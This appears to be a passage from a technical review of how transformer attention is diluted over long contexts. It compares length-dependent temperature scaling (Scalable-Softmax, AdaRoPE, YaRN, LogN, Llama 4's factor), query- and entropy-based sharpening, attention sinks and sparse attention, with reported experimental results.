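Nakanishi chose log n after an experiment in which a model learned a separate β for each context length, which Hayase and Karakida later repeated. Nakanishi's model had 162 million parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, in texts of 1,024 tokens. Every β started at 1, so the initial values did not favour a logarithm. After training, the values lay close to a curve of the form a₁ log n + a₂.

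The lower exponents that Hayase and Karakida found weaken the experiment's support for log n in particular, but the experiment does show that a model that can learn how much to sharpen attention will sharpen it more as the context grows.

### Six models beyond their training length

For the main comparison, Nakanishi trained models of the same size on about 419 billion tokens, again in texts of 1,024 tokens. One variant fixed s at 1, and another added a learned constant b to the factor, making it s log n + b. Two more began with ordinary softmax and switched to SSMax, one for the last eighth of training and one after training ended.

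To test the models on longer texts, Nakanishi raised the base of the rotary position encoding from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows most of its rotations, and did no further training. For the retrieval test, Nakanishi hid a sentence giving a seven-digit number for a city in the context and prompted the models for that number, having first trained them to answer questions on about 87,000 short examples. Nakanishi ran 1,000 trials with the sentence at each of five depths for every context length.

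| Model | Training loss | Loss on texts up to 20,000 tokens | Retrieval beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | highest of the first four | rises clearly | fails beyond short contexts |
| SSMax | about 0.008 below softmax | stays low to about 10,000 tokens | works to about 10,000 tokens |
| SSMax, s fixed at 1 | similar to SSMax | similar to SSMax | noticeably worse than SSMax |
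| SSMax with a bias b | lowest | between softmax and SSMax | between softmax and SSMax |
| SSMax for the last eighth of training | – | fairly close to SSMax | far below SSMax, better than softmax |
| SSMax only after training | – | worse on short contexts | slightly below the previous row |

A loss reduction of 0.008 lowers perplexity by about 0.8%, so the benefit within the training length is small. The gain on longer texts is much larger, but reduced dilution may explain only part of it. Changing the rotary base made the softmax model worse even on short texts and affected the SSMax models less, so the comparison also reflects how well each model tolerates a changed position encoding.

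Anson and colleagues' retrieval tests provide some independent support. Log n scaling helped there too, though far less with ordinary RoPE than with p-RoPE.

Nakanishi also measured each head's "needle score", the total weight it gives to the hidden number's seven digits when the model produces the first token of its answer. In a text of 8,000 tokens, the best of the softmax model's 144 heads scored close to zero, while several SSMax heads put substantial weight on the digits. SSMax, with or without a learned s, returned the whole number. The bias model and the two models that switched got only the first digit.

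Over 100 such trials per model, a high top score usually went with a correct answer. This is better evidence for dilution than retrieval accuracy alone, because it locates the failure in the attention step. But a near-zero score could also mean that the softmax heads were attending to the wrong place.

The effect of fixing s at 1 is puzzling because a head can reproduce any s by multiplying its query matrix by the same number, so the two variants can represent exactly the same functions. The difference in retrieval must come from how training proceeds or, since there was only one model of each kind, from chance. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters during training, may be the cause. Nakanishi applied it to matrices but not to single numbers such as s, so a learned s lets a head become sharper without needing larger matrix entries, which weight decay would shrink.

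A more natural explanation for the bias is that log n rises only from 5.3 to 6.9 between 200 and 1,024 tokens, so a head can reach roughly the right sharpness with a large b and a small s. This fits the training texts well, but the resulting β grows too slowly on longer ones.

Switching to SSMax after training also has a built-in drawback. Nakanishi set s to 0.168 for the switched models so that β would average 1 over the training lengths. Attention is then flatter than it was during training in contexts shorter than about 380 tokens, and sharper in longer ones. At the tenth token, β is only 0.39. The flatter attention would account for the higher loss on short contexts. The model that spent its last 25,000 training steps with SSMax had time to adjust to the change.

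### Heads that ought to spread out

Extra sharpness can harm a head that combines information from the whole text. Multiplying its scores changes the attention weights unless the scores are all equal, and real scores vary. If they follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.5, the effective number of tokens, exp(H), is about 88% of the context at any length with ordinary softmax. With SSMax and s = 0.43, it is 33% of a thousand-token context and 1.2% of a million-token context.

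A head can avoid this by learning a smaller s or by producing more similar scores. But under SSMax, β doubles between a thousand and a million tokens in every head, whatever its s. With the bias term, a head could have kept β constant by setting s to zero and b to 1, but the bias weakened long-context performance.

Wang and colleagues propose AdaRoPE, which gives each head its own growth rate. They justify it with two theorems about the effective number of tokens. Both theorems cover the whole family of effective numbers, including exp(H) and the sum-of-squares version.

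The theorem for retrieval heads is about how much a head's output changes when a text gets longer but the scores of the original tokens stay the same. If the added tokens take a share p of the weight, the new output is 1 − p times the old output plus p times the attention-weighted average of the added tokens' values. When the added weight is thinly spread, the sum-of-squares effective number rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − p)², so a 1% rise means that the added tokens took about 0.5% of the weight. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a small enough rise in the effective number guarantees a small change in the output.

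The theorem shows only that a constant effective number is enough for retrieval, though they conclude that retrieval requires a low and constant one. If a text repeats the sentence that a head retrieves, the head's effective number can double without any change in its output. The theorem also doesn't cover a head whose β changes with length, because changing β changes the original scores. In such a head, a sink can keep the effective number constant while the target's weight shrinks.

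The theorem for aggregating heads does establish a requirement. If a head should weight tokens by their relative position in the text, its effective number must grow in proportion to n for its attention weights to stay close to the intended ones. The simplest case is a plain average. With an error of at most 0.1 in the theorem's measure of distance, the effective number can then be at most about 10% below n, so a head averaging a million tokens must have an effective number of at least 905,000.

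Under the Gaussian model, the two aims call for different growth in β. To give a head a sum-of-squares effective number E, Wang and colleagues derive

β = √(log(n/E))/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The formula applies if E grows clearly faster than √n. A head that should always attend to a tenth of the text needs the same β at every length, because n/E stays at 10. If E should grow like n^0.75, β has to grow like √(log n). A β that grows faster than √(log n) eventually reduces E to one.

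### What growth rates do heads learn?

AdaRoPE doesn't assign heads to these categories. Each head multiplies its scores by

β = (1/τ) · [log(1 + max(n, N)/N)]^γ,

where N is a reference length, usually the model's original context length when the aim is to extend it. The head learns τ, which sets the overall level, and γ, which sets the growth. Up to N tokens, β stays constant. If γ is zero, it stays constant beyond N too.

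In models trained with AdaRoPE from the start, γ was highest in the first layer and settled near 0.1 in most later ones. Heads with a larger γ tended to have a smaller effective number. For example, a head in layer 7 with a learned γ of 0.371 had a small effective number at every length, while a head in layer 3 with a learned γ of 0.019 had an effective number that grew with the text. At eight times the reference length, a γ of 0.371 raises β by 53%, a γ of 0.1 by 12%, and a γ of 0.019 by 2%. Su's formula raises β by 23% in every head when the context grows eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

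Wang and colleagues also compared per-head scaling with a fixed logarithmic rule shared by all heads, in a model with 430 million parameters. Average accuracy on seven standard language tests was 51.2% with per-head scaling, 50.8% without scaling and 50.6% with the fixed rule. Training losses were 2.663, 2.683 and 2.687 respectively. The accuracy differences are small enough to be noise, and the tests mostly use short texts. The losses are more informative and suggest that the fixed rule did not help this model.

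### How much does per-head scaling add?

Wang and colleagues used AdaRoPE to extend two models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They compared it with YaRN, which adjusts rotation speeds and sharpness by the same rule in every head. In one setting, they froze the model's weights and trained only AdaRoPE's parameters, on 100 samples from a collection of books. In the other, they also fine-tuned the model on about 600 million tokens with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. The figures are scores on RULER.

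| Model and method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, frozen, YaRN | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, frozen, AdaRoPE | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, YaRN | 83.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, AdaRoPE | 84.0 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

The 39-point gap at 64,000 tokens is misleading on its own, because AdaRoPE had some training on long texts and YaRN had none. With equal long-text training, the gap fell to 7.5 points. AdaRoPE also preserved short-context performance better in the frozen model, which scored 82.4 at 8,000 tokens before any changes.

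These results still combine two changes, since AdaRoPE learns each head's rotation speeds as well as its sharpness. Wang and colleagues separated the two changes in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM, keeping its weights frozen.

| SmolLM, frozen | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 24.7 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| Per-head sharpness only | 27.9 | 20.4 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
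| Per-head rotation speeds only | 18.3 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 10.0 |
| Both | 30.1 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

Per-head sharpness alone beat YaRN at every length, but by only 0.7 to 3.1 points. It added more when rotation speeds could also adapt. All four versions did badly at 8,000 tokens, where the unmodified model scored 48.5, so SmolLM is a poor basis for judging how much a stronger model would benefit.

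Wang and colleagues tested which heads in a smaller SmolLM need their own setting. They returned one head at a time to its starting values of τ and γ and measured how much the model's loss on long texts rose. Resetting most heads made almost no difference, but resetting a few raised the loss much more. No single head accounted for most of AdaRoPE's advantage over YaRN.

### Sharpness that depends on the query

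A fixed schedule gives a head the same sharpness for every query at a given length. But the same head might need to find one name for one token and summarise a passage for the next. Selective Attention, which Zhang, Chang and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses this by computing the temperature from the query. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does this with a small neural network and ignores the context length. By itself, it is therefore a weak remedy for dilution. If the scaling factor is a continuous function of the query and queries stay in a bounded region, the factor is bounded too, and the proof that every weight tends to zero still applies.

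TabICLv2 adjusts its attention scores using both the query and the context length. It is a transformer that predicts a missing column of a table from rows in which that column is filled in. In the part that makes the prediction, those rows are the context, so n is the number of filled-in rows. Its version of SSMax, which Qu and colleagues call query-aware scalable softmax (QASSMax), multiplies each entry of a query by two factors. A small network computes the first factor from log n. The second, which another small network computes from the query itself, is limited to between 0 and 2 so that it doesn't overwhelm the effect of length.

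QASSMax scales each entry of the query separately, so it can change the query's direction and which row scores highest. A single β changes only the temperature, which leaves the order of the scores the same. QASSMax could therefore correct some errors that sharpening alone would make worse.

Qu and colleagues tested this on points in a plane. One class had a single example, and the other had four clusters, which they enlarged to 15,000 examples. The model had to classify 20 test points close to the single example. It had trained on tables of 1,024 rows, including the rows to be predicted. Without scaling, accuracy fell and attention entropy rose relative to its maximum as the clusters grew. SSMax degraded less, but still substantially at the largest sizes, while QASSMax kept accuracy at 100%.

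Tables isolate dilution better than long texts do, because their rows have no natural order. The paper describes RoPE only in the part of the model that compares columns, so adding rows lengthens the context without creating unfamiliar positions. The toy task is still an extreme case, with only one relevant row among thousands.

On 60 real datasets, adding QASSMax to a model without length scaling raised its Elo rating by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of direct comparisons. A better training algorithm gave about the same gain. These datasets had at most 2,048 training rows, so the benefit wasn't limited to extreme lengths. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of log n from the effects of the query or the entry-by-entry scaling.

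Training on larger tables also helped. On real datasets with more than 10,000 rows, the model trained only on tables of 1,024 rows had an average rank of 14.9 among the methods tested, about the same as XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Further training on tables of up to 10,240 rows improved its rank to 5.5, and training on tables of up to 60,000 rows improved it to 4.7. The model used QASSMax throughout, so its learned length correction did not replace training on longer contexts.

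### Sharpness that depends on entropy

Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the temperature according to how widely a head spreads its attention. Their method, adaptive temperature, computes the ordinary weights and their entropy H, chooses a new β from H, and applies softmax again. The method works without retraining the model.

They didn't set β as high as possible, because the target may not have the highest score. Suppose one token scores 1 above the target and a thousand others score 4 below it. The target's weight rises from 0.05 at β = 1 to 0.13 at β = 1.7, as the low-scoring tokens lose weight. It then falls to 0.02 at β = 4, because the higher-scoring token gets almost all the weight.

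To find a good compromise, Veličković and colleagues collected inputs for the max-retrieval task in which the highest item did not get the highest score. For each one, they found the temperature that gave the item the most weight, and then fitted a curve to the results:

β = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴.

They apply the formula only where it gives a β above 1. β is about 1.3 at an entropy of 1, peaks near 2.4 at an entropy of 4, and drops below 1 again at an entropy of about 5.9, which is the entropy of attention spread equally over roughly 380 items. A head that spreads its attention more widely than that gets no sharpening, even though dilution is worst there.

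Over ten training runs, adaptive temperature made no significant difference at 16 or 32 items but improved accuracy at every larger size. Accuracy still fell with size, from 94.5% at 64 items to 72.5% at 512 and 39.4% at 2,048. The correction helped a head that was losing its target, but didn't make it reliable at new sizes.

Veličković and colleagues found that the same curve did not work well when they applied it directly to Gemma 2B on algorithmic tasks written as text. Many numbers in those tasks take up several tokens, so a head that reads a number has to divide its weight among those tokens. The curve came from a task in which one item should get all the weight, so it pushes such a head towards a single token.

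Fitting a new curve for Gemma would require knowing what each relevant head should attend to, since high entropy is normal in a head that aggregates information. Veličković and colleagues considered that a separate research project, so they instead fine-tuned Gemma with adaptive temperature applied so that its heads could learn to work with it.

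## Which length corrections do released models use?

The length corrections documented for released models are simpler than per-head or per-query scaling. Each uses the same formula for every head it covers, with no learned strength. YaRN, the most fully tested of them, also changes the position encoding, so it is hard to tell how much of its benefit comes from countering dilution.

### YaRN's temperature

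*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) extends a model's context window by slowing some of RoPE's rotations, so that distances beyond the training length produce angles that occurred in training. In the Llama family, it slows pairs of entries that complete less than one full turn over the training length by a factor of s, the new context length divided by the old one. It leaves pairs that complete more than 32 turns unchanged, because they encode the order of nearby tokens, and partially slows the pairs in between.

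YaRN also multiplies every query and every key by 0.1 log s + 1. A score is a product of the two, so the factor on the score is the square:

β = (0.1 log s + 1)².

Extending the context sixteenfold gives a factor of 1.63. Software can build this factor into its precomputed table of rotations, so applying it requires no change to the attention code and takes no extra time.

Multiplying out the square gives 1 + 0.2 log s + 0.01(log s)². Hayase and Karakida classify YaRN's rate as (log n)² because of the last term, but that term contributes only 0.08 of the 0.63 increase at s = 16. It exceeds the middle term only when the extension ratio is above about 485 million. At practical ratios, YaRN is close to the constant-weight rule, β = 1 + log(n/N)/Δ, with a margin Δ of about 5.

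Peng and colleagues based the formula on experiments, not on that resemblance. They ran LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters at several extension ratios, without fine-tuning, and found the factor that gave the lowest perplexity at each ratio. They then fitted a curve to these factors, and the same values worked fairly well for Llama 2. Chen and colleagues offered their theoretical justification two years later, so it played no part in choosing the constant 0.1.

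### Does YaRN's temperature correct dilution?

One of Peng and colleagues' tests suggests that the temperature mainly corrects something other than the thinning of attention with length. They extended LLaMA 7B's context eightfold, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and tried different factors on 896 documents. They split each document into eight segments of 2,048 tokens, and the best factor was mostly the same in every segment.

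If the temperature corrected for dilution, the best factor would depend on a token's position. A token in the first segment attends to at most 2,048 tokens, as in training, so it needs no sharpening. With a margin of 5, the last token of the document needs a β of 1.42. A constant best factor makes more sense if the temperature compensates for the slower rotations, which affect early and late tokens alike.

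The ablation supports the same conclusion. It compares the perplexity of YaRN on ten long documents with that of a version that has the slower rotations but no temperature. The unmodified LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Extension of LLaMA 7B | 2,048 tokens, rotations only | 2,048 tokens, with temperature | Full new length, rotations only | Full new length, with temperature |
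|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.12 | 4.07 | 3.71 | 3.67 |
| 4 times | 4.39 | 4.19 | 4.11 | 3.65 |
| 8 times | 4.98 | 4.37 | 5.79 | 3.33 |
| 16 times | 6.04 | 4.61 | above 10 | 3.45 |
| 16 times, fine-tuned | 4.14 | 4.19 | 2.81 | 2.77 |

Slowing the rotations for a sixteenfold extension raised perplexity from 4.05 to 6.04 even at 2,048 tokens, where the context is no longer than in training. The temperature reversed about 70% of that increase. It helped much more at 32,768 tokens, perhaps partly because it countered dilution, but the slower rotations may also do more damage in longer texts.

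Slower rotations can flatten attention by themselves. If a head uses a slow rotation to tell tokens apart by distance, a sixteenfold slowdown gives two tokens 160 places apart the same angle between them that two tokens 10 places apart had before, so their scores become more alike. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports this effect within a 4,000-token training window, where stronger slowing dispersed attention and weaker slowing concentrated it. In a 5,000-token window, entropy first fell and then rose as the slowing increased. Slowing the rotations can therefore make attention sharper or flatter, depending on the amount of slowing and the length of the text.

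After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the temperature improved perplexity by only 0.04 at 32,768 tokens and made it slightly worse at 2,048. The model had evidently learned most of the adjustment the temperature had provided.

Perplexity also doesn't fully measure long-context ability, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. When the context grew past 100,000 tokens, the perplexity of Code Llama 13B, Meta's model for programming, rose, but the model could still find a hidden number in a text of 128,000 tokens. A temperature that minimises perplexity may therefore not be the best one for retrieval.

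### LogN in the first Qwen models

Alibaba's first Qwen models used log-length scaling directly. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls it LogN-Scaling and justifies it with Su's entropy argument. The factor is Su's log n/log N beyond the training length N, and 1 otherwise.

Qwen applies LogN at inference but not during training. The model's code, in Hugging Face's *Update modeling_qwen.py, fix logn bug*, looks up a factor for each token's position and multiplies the token's query by it. It doesn't scale the key, so the factor multiplies each attention score only once.

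Bai and colleagues trained Qwen-7B on texts of 2,048 tokens and measured its perplexity on academic papers. They adjusted its rotary encoding with dynamic NTK-aware interpolation, which raises the encoding's base as the text grows.

| Qwen-7B | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.78 | 39.35 | 469.81 | 2,645.09 |
| Adjusted rotations | 3.78 | 3.59 | 3.66 | 5.71 |
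| Adjusted rotations and LogN | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.62 |
| Adjusted rotations, LogN and attention windows | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.49 | 4.32 |

Adjusting the rotations brought perplexity down from 2,645 to 5.71, so unfamiliar positions caused nearly all of the collapse. Adding LogN reduced perplexity by another 19% at 16,384 tokens, where the LogN factor reaches 1.27, but made almost no difference at twice the training length.

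Both rows use the same rule for the rotations, so the 19% is the effect of LogN alone. But LogN may have helped partly by offsetting a flattening that the adjusted rotations caused. The correction was also incomplete. Perplexity still rose between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, although more context should make prediction easier. Hayase and Karakida later found that a stronger factor worked better in their tests on Qwen-7B-Chat.

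The attention windows reduced perplexity further by limiting how many tokens each token could attend to. Bai and colleagues gave the lower layers shorter windows because those layers were more sensitive to the longer context.

### Llama 4's stepwise factor

Llama 4 applies its length correction only in layers where the number of competing tokens can keep growing. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects Meta's published statements about the models, reports that Llama 4 Scout mixes RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding. Meta says it scales the attention temperature at inference to help the model handle longer texts.

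vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, describes the mix as three RoPE layers for every layer without position encoding. In a RoPE layer, a token can attend only to tokens in its own chunk of the text. The default chunk size in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is 8,192 tokens, so attention in those layers can't become more diluted beyond that length. The remaining layers attend to the whole text.

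In vLLM's code for Llama 4, those remaining layers multiply each query by

β = 1 + 0.1 log(⌊n/8,192⌋ + 1),

where n is the number of tokens the query can attend to and the brackets mean rounding down. The factor is 1 for the first 8,191 tokens and 1.07 for the next 8,192. It keeps rising in steps, to 1.28 at 131,072 tokens and 1.48 at a million.

According to a comment in the code, which cites Nakanishi's paper on Scalable-Softmax, the function is customised to leave short contexts unchanged. The resulting correction is much weaker than Scalable-Softmax. At eight times 8,192 tokens, Llama 4's factor is 1.22, whereas the earlier model without position encoding needed 1.8 at eight times its training length. The comparison is loose, because Llama 4 has layers both with and without position encoding and may have been trained on contexts longer than 8,192 tokens.

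The formula comes from vLLM's implementation, not Meta's own code. The vLLM team compared its implementation's scores on MMLU Pro and ChartQA with those Meta reported and found close agreement. But these benchmarks mostly use short prompts, for which the factor is 1, so they don't test the formula.

Llama 4 would be well suited to measuring the effect of temperature alone, because the layers that use the factor have no rotations to adjust. Switching the factor on and off would change only the sharpness of attention.

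### From 8,192 to 131,072 tokens

Suppose a developer extends a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, a ratio of 16. The logarithms of the two lengths are 9.01 and 11.78, and the logarithm of the ratio is 2.77. For the last token of a full-length text, the factors are:

- **YaRN:** (0.1 × 2.77 + 1)² = 1.63
- **LogN:** 11.78/9.01 = 1.31
- **Llama 4:** 1 + 0.1 × log 17 = 1.28

Under the constant-weight rule, β must be 1 + 2.77/Δ, which equals LogN's 1.31 when the margin Δ is 9.0. The table compares three margins, assuming that all competitors have equal scores and that the margin before scaling doesn't change.

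| Target's margin | Weight at 8,192 tokens | β needed to keep it | Weight at 131,072, no correction | Llama 4 | LogN | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 1.55 | 0.0011 | 0.0046 | 0.0052 | 0.026 |
| 9.0 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.059 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.9996 |

LogN and Llama 4 give similar results despite their different formulas. With both, a target that already held half the weight roughly keeps it, but a target with a margin of 5 loses about 70% of its weight. YaRN slightly strengthens the weaker target and gives the one with a margin of 9 almost all the weight. No single factor suits all three targets, which is one reason Wang and colleagues learn a separate factor for each head.

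These figures overstate YaRN's sharpness if the slower rotations reduce the margins. For example, if they shrank every margin by a fifth, YaRN's factor of 1.63 would have about the same effect as LogN's 1.31 on the original margins. We can't tell from the formulas alone which method produces sharper attention.

LogN's factor also depends on the starting length, while YaRN's depends only on the extension ratio. For an extension from 65,536 to about a million tokens, YaRN's factor is still 1.63, but LogN's falls to 1.25 because its formula assumes that a model trained on longer texts has learned larger margins.

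### What happens to short prompts?

YaRN's usual version sets s once for the whole model, so even a prompt of 100 tokens gets the factor intended for the longest text. Peng and colleagues also describe a dynamic version, which recalculates s from the current text length and leaves the model unchanged up to its training length. LogN and Llama 4 set each token's factor from its position.

| Tokens so far | YaRN, fixed | YaRN, dynamic | LogN | Llama 4 |
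|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,384 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 32,768 | 1.63 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 65,536 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 131,072 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.28 |

In LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning, the fixed version for a sixteenfold extension raised perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 4.05 to 4.61. The dynamic version kept it at 4.05 and matched the fixed version at 32,768 tokens.

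Fine-tuning removes most of the harm done by a fixed factor. Peng and colleagues tested the fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on four standard benchmarks with short prompts. The average score was 49.7 for the original model, 47.8 with slower rotations alone and 47.6 with the temperature as well. Adding the temperature barely changed the average, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 32.7 to 30.0.

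Dynamic scaling complicates text generation. To save time, programs normally store each token's key after rotating it. When s changes, every key needs a new rotation, so the program must store the unrotated keys instead and rotate them again. A factor that depends on position and multiplies only the query leaves the stored keys valid. It also gives early tokens in a long document the same factor they would get in a short one.

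The correction a model uses can also depend on the serving software's settings. By default, vLLM applies Llama 4's temperature factor only if the operator allows contexts of more than 32,768 tokens. The last token of a 20,000-token prompt therefore gets a factor of 1.11 on a server that allows longer contexts and 1 on a server that doesn't.

### Newer open models

Mistral has combined the two approaches. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of open models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, whose context Mistral extended from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. It used YaRN and a position-dependent temperature, for which it cites Nakanishi and Meta. Mistral applied both during a long-context training stage, so the models' parameters could adapt to them, whereas Qwen's models were not trained with LogN.

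Mistral describes the architecture and training stage without giving constants for either method or specifying whether it kept YaRN's own temperature. If Mistral used Llama 4's formula with 16,384 in place of 8,192, the position-based factor would reach 1.28 at the full length. If it also kept YaRN's standard factor of 1.63, the two together would multiply the scores by 2.09.

Later Qwen models appear to have replaced LogN with YaRN. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, lists three techniques for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3: a higher rotary base, YaRN and a method that divides long texts into chunks. YaRN has its own temperature that sharpens attention, so dropping LogN didn't necessarily reduce sharpening. For a fourfold extension to 131,072 tokens, YaRN multiplies attention scores by 1.30, and LogN multiplies them by 1.13 at the full length.

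Other open models may have no length correction for the scores. The survey lists only NTK-aware interpolation for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has a context window of 256,000 tokens. It lists that method and a higher rotary base for MiniCPM-128K. Both techniques change the rotations and not the temperature, though the survey's brief entries could omit a temperature factor.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the code and weights of their main commercial models private, so outsiders can't check whether GPT, Claude or Gemini models scale their attention scores with length. Good performance on long texts doesn't prove that they do, because training could have made attention equally sharp without an explicit scaling factor.

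## Do sinks, sparse attention or sharpening work at a million tokens?

At about a million tokens, sharpening attention or discarding most of the context greatly improved a small retrieval model that otherwise failed almost completely. Adding a sink barely helped. This evidence comes mainly from *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which describes BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that picks the document that answers a question from up to 10,000 in its context.

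### What does an added sink change?

An added sink is an empty slot with its own score, b, and no value vector. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the real tokens, the weight of token i becomes

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (Z + e^b).

With a sink, each token's weight is its ordinary softmax weight multiplied by Z/(Z + e^b), a factor that is the same for every token. A head can therefore write less when it finds nothing useful, which can keep its output from overwhelming that of heads that did find the target. But the sink doesn't raise the target's weight relative to other tokens' weights.

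An added sink with a fixed score loses weight as the context grows, just as a first-token sink does. Suppose the target scores 5, every other token scores 0 and the sink scores 7. Among a thousand tokens, the sink takes 49% of the weight and the target's weight falls from 0.129 to 0.066. Among a million, the sink takes only 0.1%, so the head's output is almost as large as it would be without the sink.

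### Which tokens should get zero weight?

If a head keeps only its 4,096 highest-scoring tokens, its entropy is at most log 4,096, or about 8.3 nats, at any context length. If the target scores 5 above the other tokens and they all score the same, it gets 3.5% of the weight, compared with 0.015% among a million tokens. The other 4,095 tokens still get 96.5% of the weight.

With α-entmax, the number of tokens that keep some weight depends on the scores. The weight of token i is

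aᵢ = max[(α − 1)sᵢ − τ, 0]^(1/(α − 1)),

where the cutoff τ makes the weights sum to one. The formula approaches softmax as α approaches 1. At α = 1.5, it becomes the square of sᵢ/2 − τ for every token above the cutoff.

This guarantees the top token a minimum weight however long the context is, which softmax does not. If the top token leads all others by at least 2, it gets all the weight. If it leads by a smaller margin Δ, it gets at least (Δ/2)², because any competitor with positive weight has sᵢ/2 above τ, and half the top token's score is at least Δ/2 higher than that. With a margin of 1 over equal competitors, the top token gets 28% of the weight among a thousand tokens and 25% among a million. Softmax would give it 0.0003% among a million.

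The same formula always gives zero weight to a target that is wrongly scored 2 or more below the top token. Sharpening by doubling the scores halves both limits, so a target that leads by 1 takes all the weight, but one that trails by 1 gets none. Vasylenko and colleagues also propose a version that adapts to context length, ASEntmax.

Forde (2026), in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport*, compared softmax with sparsemax (entmax with α = 2). In Forde's design, distant tokens exchange information through a few shared slots, and a gate divides the slots' capacity among the tokens. Forde trained small models to recall eight associations from sequences of 128 tokens, then tested them on sequences lengthened with filler. With a softmax gate, accuracy fell from 98.3% at 128 tokens to 3.5% at 262,144, but with a sparsemax gate it was still 97.4% at 262,144.

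The softmax results closely follow the formula for equal competitors. The eight relevant tokens' share of the gated capacity was 99.2% at 128 tokens, 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. With a constant margin of 7.7, the formula predicts 99.3%, 68% and 6.3%. The results clearly show dilution at a quarter of a million tokens, but the task was synthetic and the model could easily tell the filler from the associations. Forde points out that a softmax gate with length scaling could keep its share, and suggests it as a control for future work.

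### A cutoff that rises with length

Entmax still makes the weights sum to one. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, drop that requirement, so a head with no good match doesn't need a sink. They scale every query and key to length 1, which makes each score a cosine, and give zero weight to every token that scores below

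τ = c√(2 log[(n + 1)/κ]/d).

c is a learned constant, d is the number of entries in a query and κ is the number of false matches to tolerate. The cutoff grows like √(log n) because the highest of n random scores does too. If the scores of irrelevant tokens have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and c is large enough, each irrelevant token passes with probability at most κ/(n + 1), so on average fewer than κ pass per query at any context length.

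The theorem limits false matches but not missed targets, so the rising cutoff can also exclude the target. With d = 64 and both c and κ equal to 1, the cutoff rises from a cosine of 0.46 at a thousand tokens to 0.66 at a million. A target with a cosine of 0.6 would pass in contexts of up to about 100,000 tokens and get zero weight in longer ones.

Each head computes two such sets of weights, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first to cancel noise. Huang, Ding and colleagues prove that the expected number of irrelevant tokens that pass in both sets is at most κ²/(n + 1). But the proof assumes that errors in the two sets are independent, which leaves the subtraction almost nothing to cancel. Subtraction helps more when the same errors tend to appear in both sets, and the assumption rules that out.

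They report that more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero and that the model stays competitive on standard and long-context benchmarks. In their layer-by-layer analysis, only about half the weights in the middle layers are zero, but that analysis used a single nine-word sentence, so it doesn't show how sparse those layers are in a long text.

*ATMA* (Akbar, 2026) uses the same √(log n) growth for a sink's score and combines it with an inverse temperature that grows with log n. A token then needs to outscore the sink to get much weight, so the sink acts as a soft cutoff. Akbar trained 378-million-parameter models on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested them on up to 256,000. At 256,000 tokens, Akbar's model correctly predicted 34.4% of the tokens in the hidden answers when given the correct preceding tokens. Matched models with ordinary attention predicted 0.6% correctly without position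 encoding and 0.0% with RoPE.

Most of that success was on synthetic text, where the model got all five answer tokens right in 18.0% of trials. It did so in none of the trials with real PDF documents. The design also includes a recurrent memory, which stores a compressed summary of earlier text. In shorter training runs, adding it raised accuracy at 64,000 tokens by an average of 47.8 percentage points. ATMA's results therefore don't show how much the sink or the temperature contributed.

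### Pooling heads can bring dilution back

Scoring every token before discarding most of them saves little computation. Many sparse methods therefore score whole blocks of tokens first, then apply softmax only to the tokens in the best blocks. Groups of heads often share keys and values, so each group needs a single selection of blocks. Several methods compute each head's softmax weights over the blocks, average them across the group, and keep the top k blocks.

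DashAttention (Huang et al.) proves that averaging attention weights across heads is subject to dilution. The entropy of an average of several distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so if each head's entropy approaches its maximum as the context grows, the entropy of the averaged weights does too.

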